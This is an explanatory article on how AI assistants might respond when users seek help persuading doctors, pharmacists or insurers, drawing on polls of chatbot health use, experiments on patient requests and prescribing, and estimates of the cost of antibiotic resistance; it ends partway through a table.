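# How AI assistants should respond when users want help getting around medical gatekeepers

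## What is a medical gatekeeper, and what do people ask an assistant for?

A medical gatekeeper is a person, firm or system whose approval a patient needs before getting a medicine, test or referral, most familiarly the doctor who signs a prescription. Many people now consult an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, before they face a gatekeeper, and some ask it what to say. One user may want help describing a real problem in a ten-minute appointment, while another wants a made-up story that will get approval. Helping both in the same way will sometimes mean helping a patient mislead a doctor, and refusing both would deny honest patients useful help. What the assistant should do depends on the user's right to decide about their own body, honesty toward the clinician and harm to other people, and these considerations can conflict.

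### Who stands between a patient and a medicine

Many medicines require a prescription, which means a pharmacy may legally supply them only on the order of an authorised prescriber. This is usually a doctor, though many countries also authorise some nurses and pharmacists. If only a specialist can start the treatment, a referring doctor (often a general practitioner) decides whether the patient sees one. The pharmacist then checks the order for errors and dangerous combinations, and can refuse to fill it. An insurer or public health service can also decline to pay, which for an expensive drug often has the same effect as a refusal to prescribe.

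Online clinics add another kind of gatekeeper, the questionnaire. The patient fills in a form, and a clinician may approve the order without speaking to them. This is one form of telehealth, medical care at a distance by video, telephone or written message. Direct-to-consumer prescribing is a narrower term for prescribing by online companies that advertise to patients and often also sell the medicine. A company that sells what it prescribes has a financial reason to approve the order, while a family doctor who holds a video appointment usually earns nothing from the sale of the drug.

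Gatekeepers also differ in how much they can find out for themselves. A doctor in the same room can look into an ear or send urine to a laboratory, while a form can only collect what the patient types. A script (wording prepared in advance for use with a gatekeeper) therefore has the most influence where the decision rests on the patient's account alone.

### What a prescription requirement is for

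The most obvious purpose of gatekeeping is to protect the patient. For example, contraceptive pills that contain oestrogen raise the risk of blood clots, so prescribers ask about blood pressure, smoking and migraine before renewing a prescription.

A requirement can also protect other people, and antibiotics are the standard example. Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, grows with the use of those drugs. Part of the harm from an unnecessary course therefore falls on people other than the patient. Antibiotic stewardship means organised efforts to limit antibiotics to the patients who need them, for as long as they need them.

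Diversion means that a prescribed medicine passes from the patient to somebody else, by gift, sale or theft. Controlled drugs are medicines, such as opioids and stimulants, that governments place under extra legal restrictions because people are likely to misuse them.

The last purpose is rationing. A health service with too few specialists uses referrals to decide who sees them, and an insurer uses its approval process to hold down spending. A gatekeeper may refuse even a medicine that is safe for the patient because the money or the appointment should go to someone else.

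A single rule often serves several of these purposes, and it matters which ones a request involves. Someone who gets around a check that protects only their own health mostly puts themselves at risk, while getting around a limit on antibiotics also puts strangers at some risk. A rule can also stop people it wasn't meant to stop, such as a patient who qualifies for a medicine but whose clinic has no appointments available.

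### How many people consult a chatbot

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health questions. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. A second KFF (2026) poll, in May, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reported that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons in June. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms.

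The nonprofit West Health and the pollster Gallup got a lower figure, 25%, from a survey of 5,660 adults in the last months of 2025. Most users still consult a clinician at some point. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 59% of respondents who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days did so partly because they like to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% partly because they like to do it afterwards. Of those who had used AI for health information, 46% said it made them more confident in talking to a provider. KFF likewise found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

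A sizeable minority of users turn to a chatbot after the health system has let them down. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) lists recent users' reasons, which included feeling dismissed or ignored by a provider (21%), being unable to reach one (16%) and being unable to pay (14%). Among KFF's users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. In addition, 14% of recent users told West Health and Gallup that AI advice had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. The release projects this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that 66 million people have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

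Many people outside the United States also ask AI assistants about health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that health made up between 5% and 12% of conversations, depending on the country. Microsoft's *Health Check*, an analysis of conversations with its Copilot assistant, found that one in seven questions about symptoms or managing a condition concerned someone other than the user, often a child, partner or ageing parent.

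The American polls show that a very large number of people talk to a chatbot shortly before they talk to a gatekeeper. None of the polls included "getting a doctor to agree" among the reasons respondents could choose, let alone "getting a doctor to believe something untrue". It is unknown how many of these people want a false script.

### The range of requests

The mildest request is for help understanding a condition, such as what might be causing a pain, what a test result means, or which treatments exist. This involves no gatekeeper yet, but it still carries risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had another AI model score the safety of ChatGPT's answers. It rated between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms and conditions as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. These scores reflect the model's view of how dangerous the advice was, not actual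 injuries.

People also ask assistants to help them prepare for a visit, which doctors' organisations encourage. In *Four AI prompts to help prepare for your doctor's appointment*, on the American Medical Association's website, Henry suggests that patients ask a chatbot what the physician is likely to ask them, so that they can think about their answers beforehand. Another prompt asks for a symptom tracker to share with the physician.

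Some experimental evidence suggests that structured help of this kind works better than an ordinary chat. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations that 802 American adults held with Google's Gemini model. Some participants used the model with minimal instructions, while others used it with instructions to gather their history, explain what to expect, draw up questions for the clinician and write a summary. Afterwards, 74% of the second group felt prepared for the visit and 81% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 57% and 67% of the first group. Clinicians who did not know the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of the structured sessions they reviewed and 51% of the others. The evidence comes from Google's own researchers, and only about half of the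 conversations led to a completed survey. The study also had no group that prepared without a chatbot, and it did not measure what the doctors later prescribed.

A smaller study gives a better idea of what happens in the consulting room. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients in China, most of them young women with degrees, to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks. Eighteen said the chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms accurately and clearly. One woman with ear trouble learned the typical signs of a middle-ear infection from a chatbot and concluded that she probably had one. When her doctor asked whether she was sure about one of the signs, she said yes, and the doctor examined her again and confirmed the diagnosis.

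Her story ended well, but it also shows why preparation is hard to separate from coaching. A list of typical symptoms that helps a patient notice and report real ones would also tell somebody without the illness what to claim. The doctor could check by looking into the ear, but many other conditions have no comparable visible sign.

Further along, the patient argues for a particular treatment, sometimes to an insurer. OpenAI describes a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to cover a therapy his clinician had recommended. He used ChatGPT to find and review studies and case reports for his appeal, which he won in arbitration. A company will naturally choose success stories about its own product, but this type of request is common. The patient hides nothing and wants to make the strongest honest case. Patients also do this with doctors. After consulting a chatbot,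 one woman in the study by Cao and colleagues decided to limit a course of therapy and ask for medication if her doctor recommended more therapy. The doctor agreed that this was workable.

Some users look for a more willing provider instead of trying to persuade a reluctant one. After a refusal, they ask which clinic is more likely to prescribe or which online company asks the fewest questions, and they can do this without lying to anyone. Seeking a second opinion is an ordinary part of medicine, and it may be the only remedy for a patient whose first doctor was wrong. But a patient who keeps asking can also get around a justified refusal, because only one prescriber has to agree.

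Requests begin to involve deception when the user wants to leave out facts, such as a heart condition, a past addiction or a prescription from another doctor. No patient gives a complete medical history, so an omission is deceptive only if the patient holds the fact back because it would change the decision. Some users go further and want to invent symptoms. Developers who train AI systems to interview patients already plan for this. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) lists "symptom fabrication for secondary gain" among its risks, and defines this as making up or exaggerating symptoms for an outside benefit such as medication, disability paperwork or an excuse from work. The most extreme requests are for forged documents, such as an altered prescription or a fake letter from a specialist.

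Most requests in this range involve either truthful preparation or fabrication. Truthful preparation is help with stating real symptoms, history and wishes clearly, and with arguing for them. Fabrication means inventing, exaggerating or hiding facts to change the gatekeeper's decision. The range runs from mild to serious according to honesty, but less honest requests are not always more harmful. A patient who gets an antibiotic that will not help by arguing sincerely for it adds to resistance just as much as one who lies to get it. A lie told to obtain a safe medicine may harm no one's health.

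### Four cases

Four cases show how these differences play out.

In Case A, a traveller with six days of sinus pain wants antibiotics before a trip and asks the assistant what to tell the doctor. The pain and the deadline are real, but it is less clear that an antibiotic would help. Antibiotic use also affects other people because it contributes to resistance.

In case B, a student with no diagnosis has booked an online assessment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition marked by lasting inattention, restlessness or impulsiveness. The student asks what to say. Doctors often treat ADHD with stimulants, which are controlled drugs, and the assessment depends heavily on the patient's own account. The same question could come from a student who has struggled for years and is afraid of explaining it badly, or from one who just wants pills for the exam season.

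In Case C, a woman needs a refill of her prescription contraceptive. Her clinic will not renew it until she comes in, and she cannot get an appointment. She asks how to get the medicine anyway. The visit requirement exists mainly to protect her, but going without the contraceptive also puts her at risk of an unwanted pregnancy.

The woman in case D has recurrent bladder infections and recognises the symptoms when they return. The clinicians she sees keep dismissing her, and she asks what she can say to make them listen. She is probably asking for an antibiotic, as the traveller is, so her request raises the same concern about harm to others, but unlike the traveller she can point to past tests that confirmed her infections.

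## Does what a patient says change what the doctor prescribes?

What patients say does affect what doctors prescribe, sometimes by a large amount. In randomised experiments in the United States, Britain and India, clinicians chose a treatment more often when the patient asked for it or seemed to want it. The effect depends on the drug and the setting, though. British doctors in one experiment did not give in to a patient who wanted antibiotics for a cold, and in China doctors often prescribed antibiotics to patients who had not asked for them. Nearly all of these experiments varied the request and kept the symptoms the same, so they provide much less evidence about the effect of lying than about the effect of asking.

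### Why researchers send actors

Surveys can link requests to prescriptions but can't easily establish that one causes the other. Patients who ask for a drug may be sicker than those who don't, or may have done well on it before, and either would explain why more of them leave with a prescription. Timing is also a weakness because, as Sirota, Round and colleagues (2017) note in *Expectations for antibiotics increase their prescribing*, patients in such studies typically report their expectations after the consultation, when they already know what the doctor decided.

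A standardised patient is an actor trained to present the same case to many clinicians. Researchers change a single feature of the case, such as whether the actor asks for a drug, and randomly assign each doctor a version. Because the rest of the case stays the same, a difference in prescribing too large to be chance must come from that feature. The doctors have agreed to take part, but they don't know which of their patients is the actor.

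A cheaper method is the vignette, in which doctors read or watch a case and then state what they would do. Vignettes keep the random assignment, but they measure what doctors intend to do rather than what they do with a patient in the room.

### Antidepressants

The best-known trial with actors is *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues, 2005). The researchers sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in three American cities. Some actors played patients with major depression, for which antidepressants are a standard treatment. Others played patients with adjustment disorder, a milder low mood that follows a stressful event and for which a drug is at best a borderline choice. The actors asked for an advertised brand in about a third of visits, asked for medication in general in another third,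 and made no request in the rest.

| Result in Kravitz and colleagues | Brand requested | General request | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant prescribed, major depression | 53% | 76% | 31% |
| Antidepressant prescribed, adjustment disorder | 55% | 39% | 10% |
| Minimally acceptable first care, major depression | 90% | 98% | 56% |

"Minimally acceptable" care required only one of three things: an antidepressant, a mental health referral or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Of the actors who described major depression and asked for nothing, 44% received none of these, while nearly all of those who made a request received at least one. Requests also raised prescribing for adjustment disorder from 10% to 39% or 55%, depending on the type of request, so they led both to treatment that patients needed and to treatment that they probably didn't. Kravitz told HealthDay (2005) that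 requests were "very powerful influences on physicians' decisions to prescribe", however the patient phrased them.

The phrasing of the request made some difference. Doctors who heard a general request prescribed almost twice as often for major depression as for adjustment disorder, while those who heard a brand name prescribed at about the same rate for both. A general request seems to have left doctors more room for their own judgement. Each figure comes from only about fifty visits, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but another analysis of the trial supports the same conclusion. In *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression*, deGier (2006) reports that doctors were more likely to evaluate a patient thoroughly for depression after a general request than after a brand request or none. General requests also made them more likely to ask about suicide.

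A request may affect prescribing partly by prompting the doctor to consider a particular condition. According to *Actor patients requests for medications boost prescribing for depression*, a release from the US National Institute of Mental Health, doctors considered and recorded a mental health diagnosis in 88% of the depression visits with a request and 65% of those without. For adjustment disorder, the figures were 50% and 18%.

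Doctors still often refused the requests. A later analysis of the recordings, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that they refused 36% of requests from actors portraying depression and 53% from those portraying adjustment disorder. The actors were all insured, middle-aged white women, and doctors may respond differently to a young man or to someone without insurance. There are few other studies to check this against. *Effects of direct-to-consumer advertising*, a 2016 review of research on psychiatric drugs, screened 989 articles and found four studies that had collected data at the point of care.

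### A named painkiller

Doctors have more reason to hesitate over an opioid. McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) showed short films to 192 primary care doctors in six American states. In one film, an actor played a patient with symptoms of sciatica, a nerve pain that runs from the lower back down the leg. Half of the doctors saw the patient ask for oxycodone, a strong opioid, and the other half saw the patient ask for something to help with the pain. About 20% of the doctors who saw the request for oxycodone said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% of the others. In a second film, about a patient with knee arthritis, 53% said they would prescribe Celebrex, a branded anti-inflammatory, when the patient asked for it by name, compared with 24% when the patient did not.

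In the same experiment, asking for oxycodone by name mostly changed which opioid doctors chose, rather than whether they prescribed one. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017) reports that 66% of doctors who heard the specific request would prescribe an opioid, compared with 55% of those who heard the general one, a difference that chance could explain. Patients who named oxycodone were more likely to get a strong opioid and less likely to get a weak one.

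Naming the drug also made doctors more likely to suspect drug-seeking (trying to get a medicine without a medical need for it). Of the doctors who heard the specific request, 21% listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of the others. A patient in real pain who repeats a drug name from a chatbot could therefore attract suspicion. The suspicion did not seem to change the prescription, since doctors who listed drug-seeking were about as willing to prescribe an opioid as those who didn't, but only 23 doctors listed it.

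The interviews help explain why. Of the 95 doctors who discussed the oxycodone request on tape, 52 mentioned drug-seeking, but only two of them concluded that it was the most likely explanation. The most common reason for trusting the patient was that the patient seemed truthful and the account made sense. Some doctors said they would rely on having known the patient for years, and others would prescribe a few days' supply while they waited for tests. A prescriber who meets a new patient online doesn't have that history. The doctors were also responding to filmed cases from before 2014, and American doctors have become more cautious with opioids since.

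### Antibiotics

Sirota and colleagues tested whether doctors in Britain prescribe antibiotics because a patient expects them. In their first experiment, 305 family doctors read about a 15-year-old swimmer with an ear infection. In one version her season was over, while in the other she had important competitions ahead and her mother wanted the doctor to do something. Doctors who read the second version were more willing to prescribe by a little over half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Yet the two groups gave similar estimates of how likely it was that bacteria were the cause.

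In a second experiment, 131 doctors answered yes or no to whether they would prescribe. In the ear infection case, the patient's expectations multiplied the odds of a prescription (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) by 2.3. In a second case, a man with a cold asked outright for antibiotics so that he could return to work, and the request had no detectable effect. Only 12% of doctors prescribed for him in either version. Doctors may be too sure of how to treat a cold for a request to sway them, or a blunt demand may put them off. With so few prescriptions, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

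The doctors' unchanged view of the illness suggests that they gave way without coming to believe the infection was bacterial. That fits a survey cited by Sirota and colleagues, in which 45% of family doctors said they had prescribed antibiotics for a viral infection knowing that the drugs would not work. Similarly, every doctor interviewed for *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs* (2022) had at some point granted such a request, mostly for fear of damaging the relationship with the patient, though they usually refused antibiotics and opioids.

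More recently, *Patient expectations do matter* (Wang, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2022) extended the finding to hospitals. In the study, 1,436 hospital doctors in Tuscany chose between hypothetical situations that differed in clinical uncertainty, the doctor's past prescribing and what the patient expected. The patient's expectations influenced the doctors' choices.

In China, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011, *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*) sent pairs of simulated patients with the same flu-like complaint to the same doctor. One patient in each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, and the other only described the symptoms. The informed patients got fewer antibiotics and more information about side effects, but the quality of the interaction suffered. The researchers concluded that overuse in China came largely from the supply side, since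 doctors prescribed antibiotics even when patients didn't demand them. A follow-up paper, *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* (Currie, Lin and Meng, 2012), traced most of the overuse to doctors' financial incentives rather than to what patients wanted or what doctors believed they wanted. What a patient says may therefore matter less where the prescriber profits from the sale.

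### What patients want and what doctors think they want

Doctors often prescribe to satisfy a wish they mistakenly think the patient has. In *The relationship between perceived parental expectations and pediatrician antimicrobial prescribing behavior* (1999), Mangione-Smith and colleagues surveyed 306 parents before and after they took a child with a cough, sore throat, earache or congestion to one of ten American paediatricians, and asked the doctors afterwards what they thought each parent had wanted. For illnesses presumed to be viral, doctors prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time when they thought the parent wanted them and 7% of the time when they did not think so. What the parents had actually hoped for was not associated with what the doctors prescribed. Parents who expected antibiotics and did not get them were no less satisfied.

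This study included only ten doctors, who reported their impressions after deciding whether to prescribe, so some may have justified a prescription by deciding that the parent had wanted it. Doctors who thought a parent wanted antibiotics also diagnosed a bacterial infection more often, 70% of the time compared with 31% when they did not think so. The British experiments, which randomly assigned which patients expected antibiotics, found no such shift in judgement. The American doctors may have been more likely to think a parent wanted antibiotics when the child seemed sicker.

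Later research also finds a gap between what patients want and what doctors think they want. *Revisiting patient expectations and experiences of antibiotics* (2020) cites several studies in which clinicians overestimated how many patients wanted antibiotics, especially among parents of young children. Outright requests are uncommon. In *The effect of a GP's perception of a patient request for antibiotics*, Domen, Aabenhus and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,982 consultations for cough or sore throat in 18 European countries in early 2020. The family doctors recorded a request in 12% of them. The share ranged from 2% in Germany to 49% in Greece, which may reflect how doctors interpret patients as much as how patients behave.

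When a doctor perceived a request, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic were 4.4 times as high, after the researchers adjusted for severity, fever, age and other illnesses. For example, a doctor who would otherwise prescribe antibiotics to 25% of such patients would prescribe them to about 59%. The effect was strongest in flu-like illness, where antibiotics help least because influenza is a virus. However, the same doctor recorded both the request and the prescription, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

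Doctors can perceive a request for antibiotics that a parent never made, and *Why Do Physicians Think Parents Expect Antibiotics* (Stivers et al., 2003) traces this partly to how parents talk. The odds that a doctor perceived a wish for antibiotics were about five times as high if a parent suggested a possible diagnosis, and nearly three times as high if a parent resisted a viral diagnosis. Many of these parents may only have wanted to hear that the child was not seriously ill, or that they had been right to come.

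The largest recent experiment on this question is *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024). Diarrhoea kills nearly 500,000 children a year, and most health workers in poorer countries know that oral rehydration salts are a cheap and effective treatment, yet few prescribe them. To find out why, the researchers sent actors to more than 2,000 private providers in two Indian states. Each actor described a two-year-old with diarrhoea. According to Duke University, some then showed a photo of a packet of the salts, some showed a photo of antibiotics, and others just asked what the provider recommended.

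Providers gave the salts to 28% of the actors who expressed no preference and to 55% of those who showed that they wanted them. On average, providers believed only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, although they were the most popular treatment in household surveys. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this mistaken belief accounts for 42% of the failure to prescribe the salts, compared with 5% for financial incentives and 6% for the salts being out of stock.

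When the actor asked for rehydration salts, inappropriate antibiotic use also fell by 17 percentage points, according to a further analysis of the experiment, which Duke University summarised. The analysis found that 70% of providers gave antibiotics without any sign of bacterial infection, as did 62% of those who knew that antibiotics were inappropriate. Profit made little difference here, unlike in China, so neither country's results can be generalised to the rest of the world.

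### What this means for preparing a patient

Patients who say nothing about treatment can get worse care. The American actors portraying major depression who did not ask about treatment got the worst care, and the Indian actors who expressed no preference usually left without the right medicine. An assistant could improve a hesitant user's care, without any dishonesty, by helping them say "I think I may be depressed, and I'd like to talk about treatment." Public health researchers are considering a similar approach. One suggestion, from an interview about the Indian study in Global Health NOW (2024), was to hang posters in providers' offices that tell parents to ask for rehydration salts.

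How specific the request should be depends on how clear the right treatment is. Rehydration salts are the standard remedy for a child with diarrhoea, so a parent risks little by asking for them by name. With depression or back pain, the doctor still has to work out what is wrong, and the American results suggest that patients do better to describe the problem and ask about treatment than to ask for a particular product.

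For antibiotics, good preparation may even reduce prescriptions. A user who mainly wants to know that an illness isn't serious can tell the doctor so, and add that they would be happy to go without antibiotics if they don't need them. This matters more now that people arrive with a likely diagnosis from a chatbot, since doctors in the 2003 study took a suggested diagnosis as a sign that the parent wanted a prescription. That study long predates chatbots, so it is an inference that a chatbot's diagnosis would have the same effect, but telling the doctor takes only a sentence.

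Asking for a medicine can still lead to a poor prescription, as it did for the actors with adjustment disorder. Even if the traveller with sinus pain tells the doctor only the truth, mentioning the flight date could lead the doctor to prescribe an antibiotic that won't help, much as the swimmer's competitions made British doctors more willing to prescribe. So an assistant that helps with the wording also needs to tell the user whether the medicine is likely to work.

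The experiments also offer some evidence about fabrication, because none of the actors had the illness they described. Doctors in the antidepressant trial suspected an actor in only 13% of visits. But researchers had written the cases and trained the actors, which is more help than most patients could get until recently. The experiments also compared different requests, not true and false histories, so they don't show how much a lie adds to a plain request. Tests of AI coaching to feign ADHD bear on that more directly.

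## What does an unneeded antibiotic cost the patient and everyone else?

An adult who takes an antibiotic for an ordinary sinus infection is more likely to get side effects from it than to recover sooner because of it. The course also favours resistant bacteria in the patient's body, which can make a later infection harder to treat and can spread to other people. Estimates of the cost of this resistance range from about $1 to more than $350 per course, mainly because their assumptions differ widely.

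### What the patient gains

Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed antibiotics for sinusitis, sore throat and acute bronchitis. It reports benefit as a number needed to treat, the number of people who must take the drug for one of them to do better than without it. The number needed to harm is the equivalent for side effects. A good drug has a low number needed to treat and a high number needed to harm.

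Viruses cause most sinus infections, and most clear up without treatment. Cochrane's *Antibiotics for sinus infection of short duration in adults* covers 15 trials with 3,057 participants. Without antibiotics, 46% had recovered after one week and 64% after two. When doctors diagnosed the infection from symptoms, as they usually do, 19 people had to take an antibiotic for one more to recover faster. The margin of error runs from 10 to 205, so the benefit may be close to nothing. One in eight people who took antibiotics had side effects they would otherwise have avoided, mostly stomach or bowel trouble. The reviewers concluded that antibiotics have no place in uncomplicated cases, though the trials did not include people with severe sinusitis or weakened immune systems.

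The traveller in Case A therefore has a good chance of recovering without treatment, and an antibiotic could easily cause diarrhoea. Some patients benefit more. In one trial, the number needed to treat fell to four among people whose CT scan showed fluid or a completely clouded sinus, but scanning everyone would expose many people to radiation for little gain. Antibiotics may also prevent rare complications. *Treatment of sinusitis in children* cites a study in which about 5 in 10,000 episodes led to orbital cellulitis, a dangerous infection around the eye, and antibiotics lowered that risk. Doctors would have to treat a very large number of children to prevent one case.

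Antibiotics do more for a sore throat, at least for a few days. According to Cochrane's *Antibiotics for adults and children with sore throats* (2021), doctors need to treat slightly fewer than six people for one more to be free of soreness on day three. By the end of a week, 82% of untreated patients have no symptoms, and doctors need to treat 18 people for one more to recover. Antibiotics also reduce rheumatic fever, a complication that can damage the heart, but it was very rare in the later trials. A throat swab helps identify who will benefit. *Treatment of acute pharyngitis in children*, which draws on an earlier version of the same review, reports that doctors need to treat 6 patients who test positive for streptococcal bacteria for one to benefit, compared with 21 who test negative.

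Acute bronchitis is a chest infection whose main symptom is a cough. Cochrane's *Antibiotic treatment for people with acute bronchitis* found that antibiotics shortened the cough by about half a day. The benefit was larger in four small trials with 275 participants, where one more person was free of coughing at follow-up for every six treated. But in 11 trials with 3,841 participants, doctors judged that about as many patients had improved on a placebo as on an antibiotic.

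| Illness | Benefit | Number needed to treat | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusitis, diagnosed from symptoms | Faster recovery | 19 | 8 |
| Sore throat | No soreness on day three | Just under 6 | Not calculated, because trials reported harms poorly |
| Sore throat | No soreness after one week | 18 | Not calculated |
| Acute bronchitis | No cough at follow-up | 6 (small trials) | 24 |

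A patient with a bad sore throat may reasonably want the modest relief that an antibiotic offers. For the typical patient with sinusitis, an antibiotic is more likely to harm than help, even before counting its effects on other people. This matters because sinusitis is so common. *Nasal steroids, irrigation, oral antibiotics, and subgroup targeting*, the plan for a new American trial, attributes nearly 20% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions to it.

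### How resistance grows in one body and spreads

Everyone carries huge numbers of bacteria in the gut, nose and throat and on the skin. Usually, a few of them can already survive a given antibiotic because of a chance mutation or a gene picked up from other bacteria. When someone swallows an antibiotic, it reaches these harmless bacteria as well as any causing the illness. It kills the susceptible ones, and the resistant ones multiply in their place. They can also pass their resistance genes to other species, including some that cause disease.

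After the patient recovers, resistant bacteria can remain in the body for months or years without causing symptoms. They spread to other people through touch and contaminated water or food, and in hospitals. They do harm when they reach a vulnerable place, such as the bladder, a surgical wound or the bloodstream, and the usual antibiotic then fails.

An antibiotic taken for a cold has no effect on the virus but still kills susceptible bacteria elsewhere in the body. Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, call this "bystander selection" and say it accounts for the vast majority of the resistance that medical use causes in people.

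Antibiotics can favour resistant strains among bacteria they weren't meant to treat, which is called bystander selection. This explanation of resistance corrects an older one. In 1945 Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that a person who took too little of it would breed resistant microbes, and would be morally responsible if somebody later died of them. Low doses do cause resistance in some infections, such as gonorrhoea. In general, though, bystander selection increases with broader drugs, which kill more kinds of bacteria, and it seems to increase with longer courses.

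### The patient's own risks

Jamrozik and Heriot list allergic reactions, organ damage and thrush as well as upset stomachs. Antibiotics also kill gut bacteria, which makes room for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and sometimes a life-threatening inflammation of the bowel. Trials with a few thousand mostly healthy people are too small to measure such rare harms well, so the numbers needed to harm in the table mostly reflect milder complaints.

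The patient is also more likely than a stranger to suffer from the resistance the course creates. Giubilini (2019), in *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons*, cites a 2010 *BMJ* review by Costelloe and colleagues as evidence that anyone who takes an antibiotic may become a carrier of resistant bacteria. *Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care and Antimicrobial Resistance*, a pilot study of hospital patients with urinary infections, cites a later review of 18 studies that consistently linked prescribing to subsequent resistance, both in minor infections and in people without symptoms. These studies are mostly observational, and people who take many antibiotics may differ from others in ways that also expose them to resistant bacteria. But the mechanism is well understood, and Jamrozik and Heriot report strong links between a person's own antibiotic use and resistance even where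 researchers find no link across the whole population.

The woman in case D keeps getting bladder infections, and the bacteria that cause them usually come from the patient's own gut. If she takes an antibiotic for a cold in March, the one she needs for her bladder in June may be less likely to work.

### How many people die

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that resistance was associated with 4.71 million deaths in 2021, of which 1.14 million were attributable to it. The associated deaths include everyone who died of a resistant infection and would have survived without the infection. The attributable deaths are only those that would have been avoided if the same infections had responded to the usual drugs. For example, if 100 people die of resistant infections and 76 of them would have died even with a working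 drug, all 100 deaths are associated with resistance but only 24 are attributable to it, which is roughly the real proportion.

The attributable figure is the better measure of deaths caused by resistance itself. Naghavi and colleagues expect it to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050, mostly among people aged 70 and over. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance rose by more than 80% in that age group but fell by more than half among children under five, largely because fewer children caught serious infections. Both totals come from statistical models that estimate deaths in countries with little or no data.

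Surveillance also shows that resistance is growing. The World Health Organization (WHO) collected laboratory results from more than 100 countries for its 2025 report. One in six bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant, according to the Fleming Fund's *WHO launches the Global Antibiotic Resistance Surveillance (GLASS) Report 2025*. AMR Insights' *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) gives regional rates as high as one in three, in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, and a rate of one in five in Africa. Resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations that the WHO tracks. Doctors are more likely to send samples for testing when a patient is very ill or treatment has failed, so the rate among everyday infections is probably lower.

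Unneeded prescriptions cause only part of this harm. Antibiotics that patients needed also select for resistance, as do antibiotics used on farms. Poor sanitation and crowded hospitals help resistant bacteria spread.

### Putting a price on one course

Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed*, tried to work out how much of the cost belongs to a single course in the United States and Thailand. They counted the extra cost of treating a resistant infection instead of a treatable one, plus the economic output lost when somebody dies. For each of five bacteria, they calculated:

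cost per dose = share due to human antibiotic use × (extra treatment cost + lost output) ÷ doses taken per year

The largest part of the American figure comes from MRSA, a form of the common skin bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists standard penicillin-type drugs. About 80,000 infections a year at $1,415 each come to $114 million. About 11,300 deaths, each valued at ten years of average economic output (roughly $523,000 after discounting), come to $5.9 billion. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that 37% of the total is due to human antibiotic use, which leaves $2.2 billion. Americans took 4.8 billion doses of the relevant antibiotics a year, so MRSA accounts for 46 cents per dose. The other four bacteria add 16 cents. At 62 cents a dose, a 15-dose course of a broad-spectrum penicillin has a resistance cost of about $9.30.

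This result depends heavily on how the calculation values a death, since lost output makes up about 98% of the American total. Shrestha and colleagues varied both the years of lost output (from 5 to 20) and the share due to human use, and got a range of $1.10 to $27.40. A method that also valued life for its own sake would give a much higher figure.

The weakest part of the estimate is the share due to human use, which is taken from a correlation between antibiotic consumption and resistance across 44 countries. A correlation of 0.37 measures how closely the two vary together, so it doesn't show that antibiotic use causes 37% of the problem. Several other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. It covers only five bacteria and the present level of resistance, and it assumes that resistant infections replace treatable ones instead of adding to them.

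On the other hand, the patient who took the course bears some of the $9.30, so not all of it is an external cost (one that falls on other people). The model is also too crude for choosing between drugs. It puts the cost of a narrow-spectrum penicillin at $18.60 per course in the United States, twice that of a broad-spectrum one, although stewardship guidelines generally prefer narrow-spectrum drugs because they affect fewer kinds of bacteria.

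A more recent estimate is far higher. *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing* starts from a projection that resistance will cost the world $100 trillion over 35 years, or about $2.8 trillion a year. It divides this by roughly 8 billion courses a year, a figure that assumes each course lasts five days, and arrives at $357 per prescription. This method attributes the entire loss to human prescriptions and none to farming or sanitation. It also divides a forecast of future losses by the present number of courses.

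| Estimate | Key assumptions | Cost per course |
|---|---|---|
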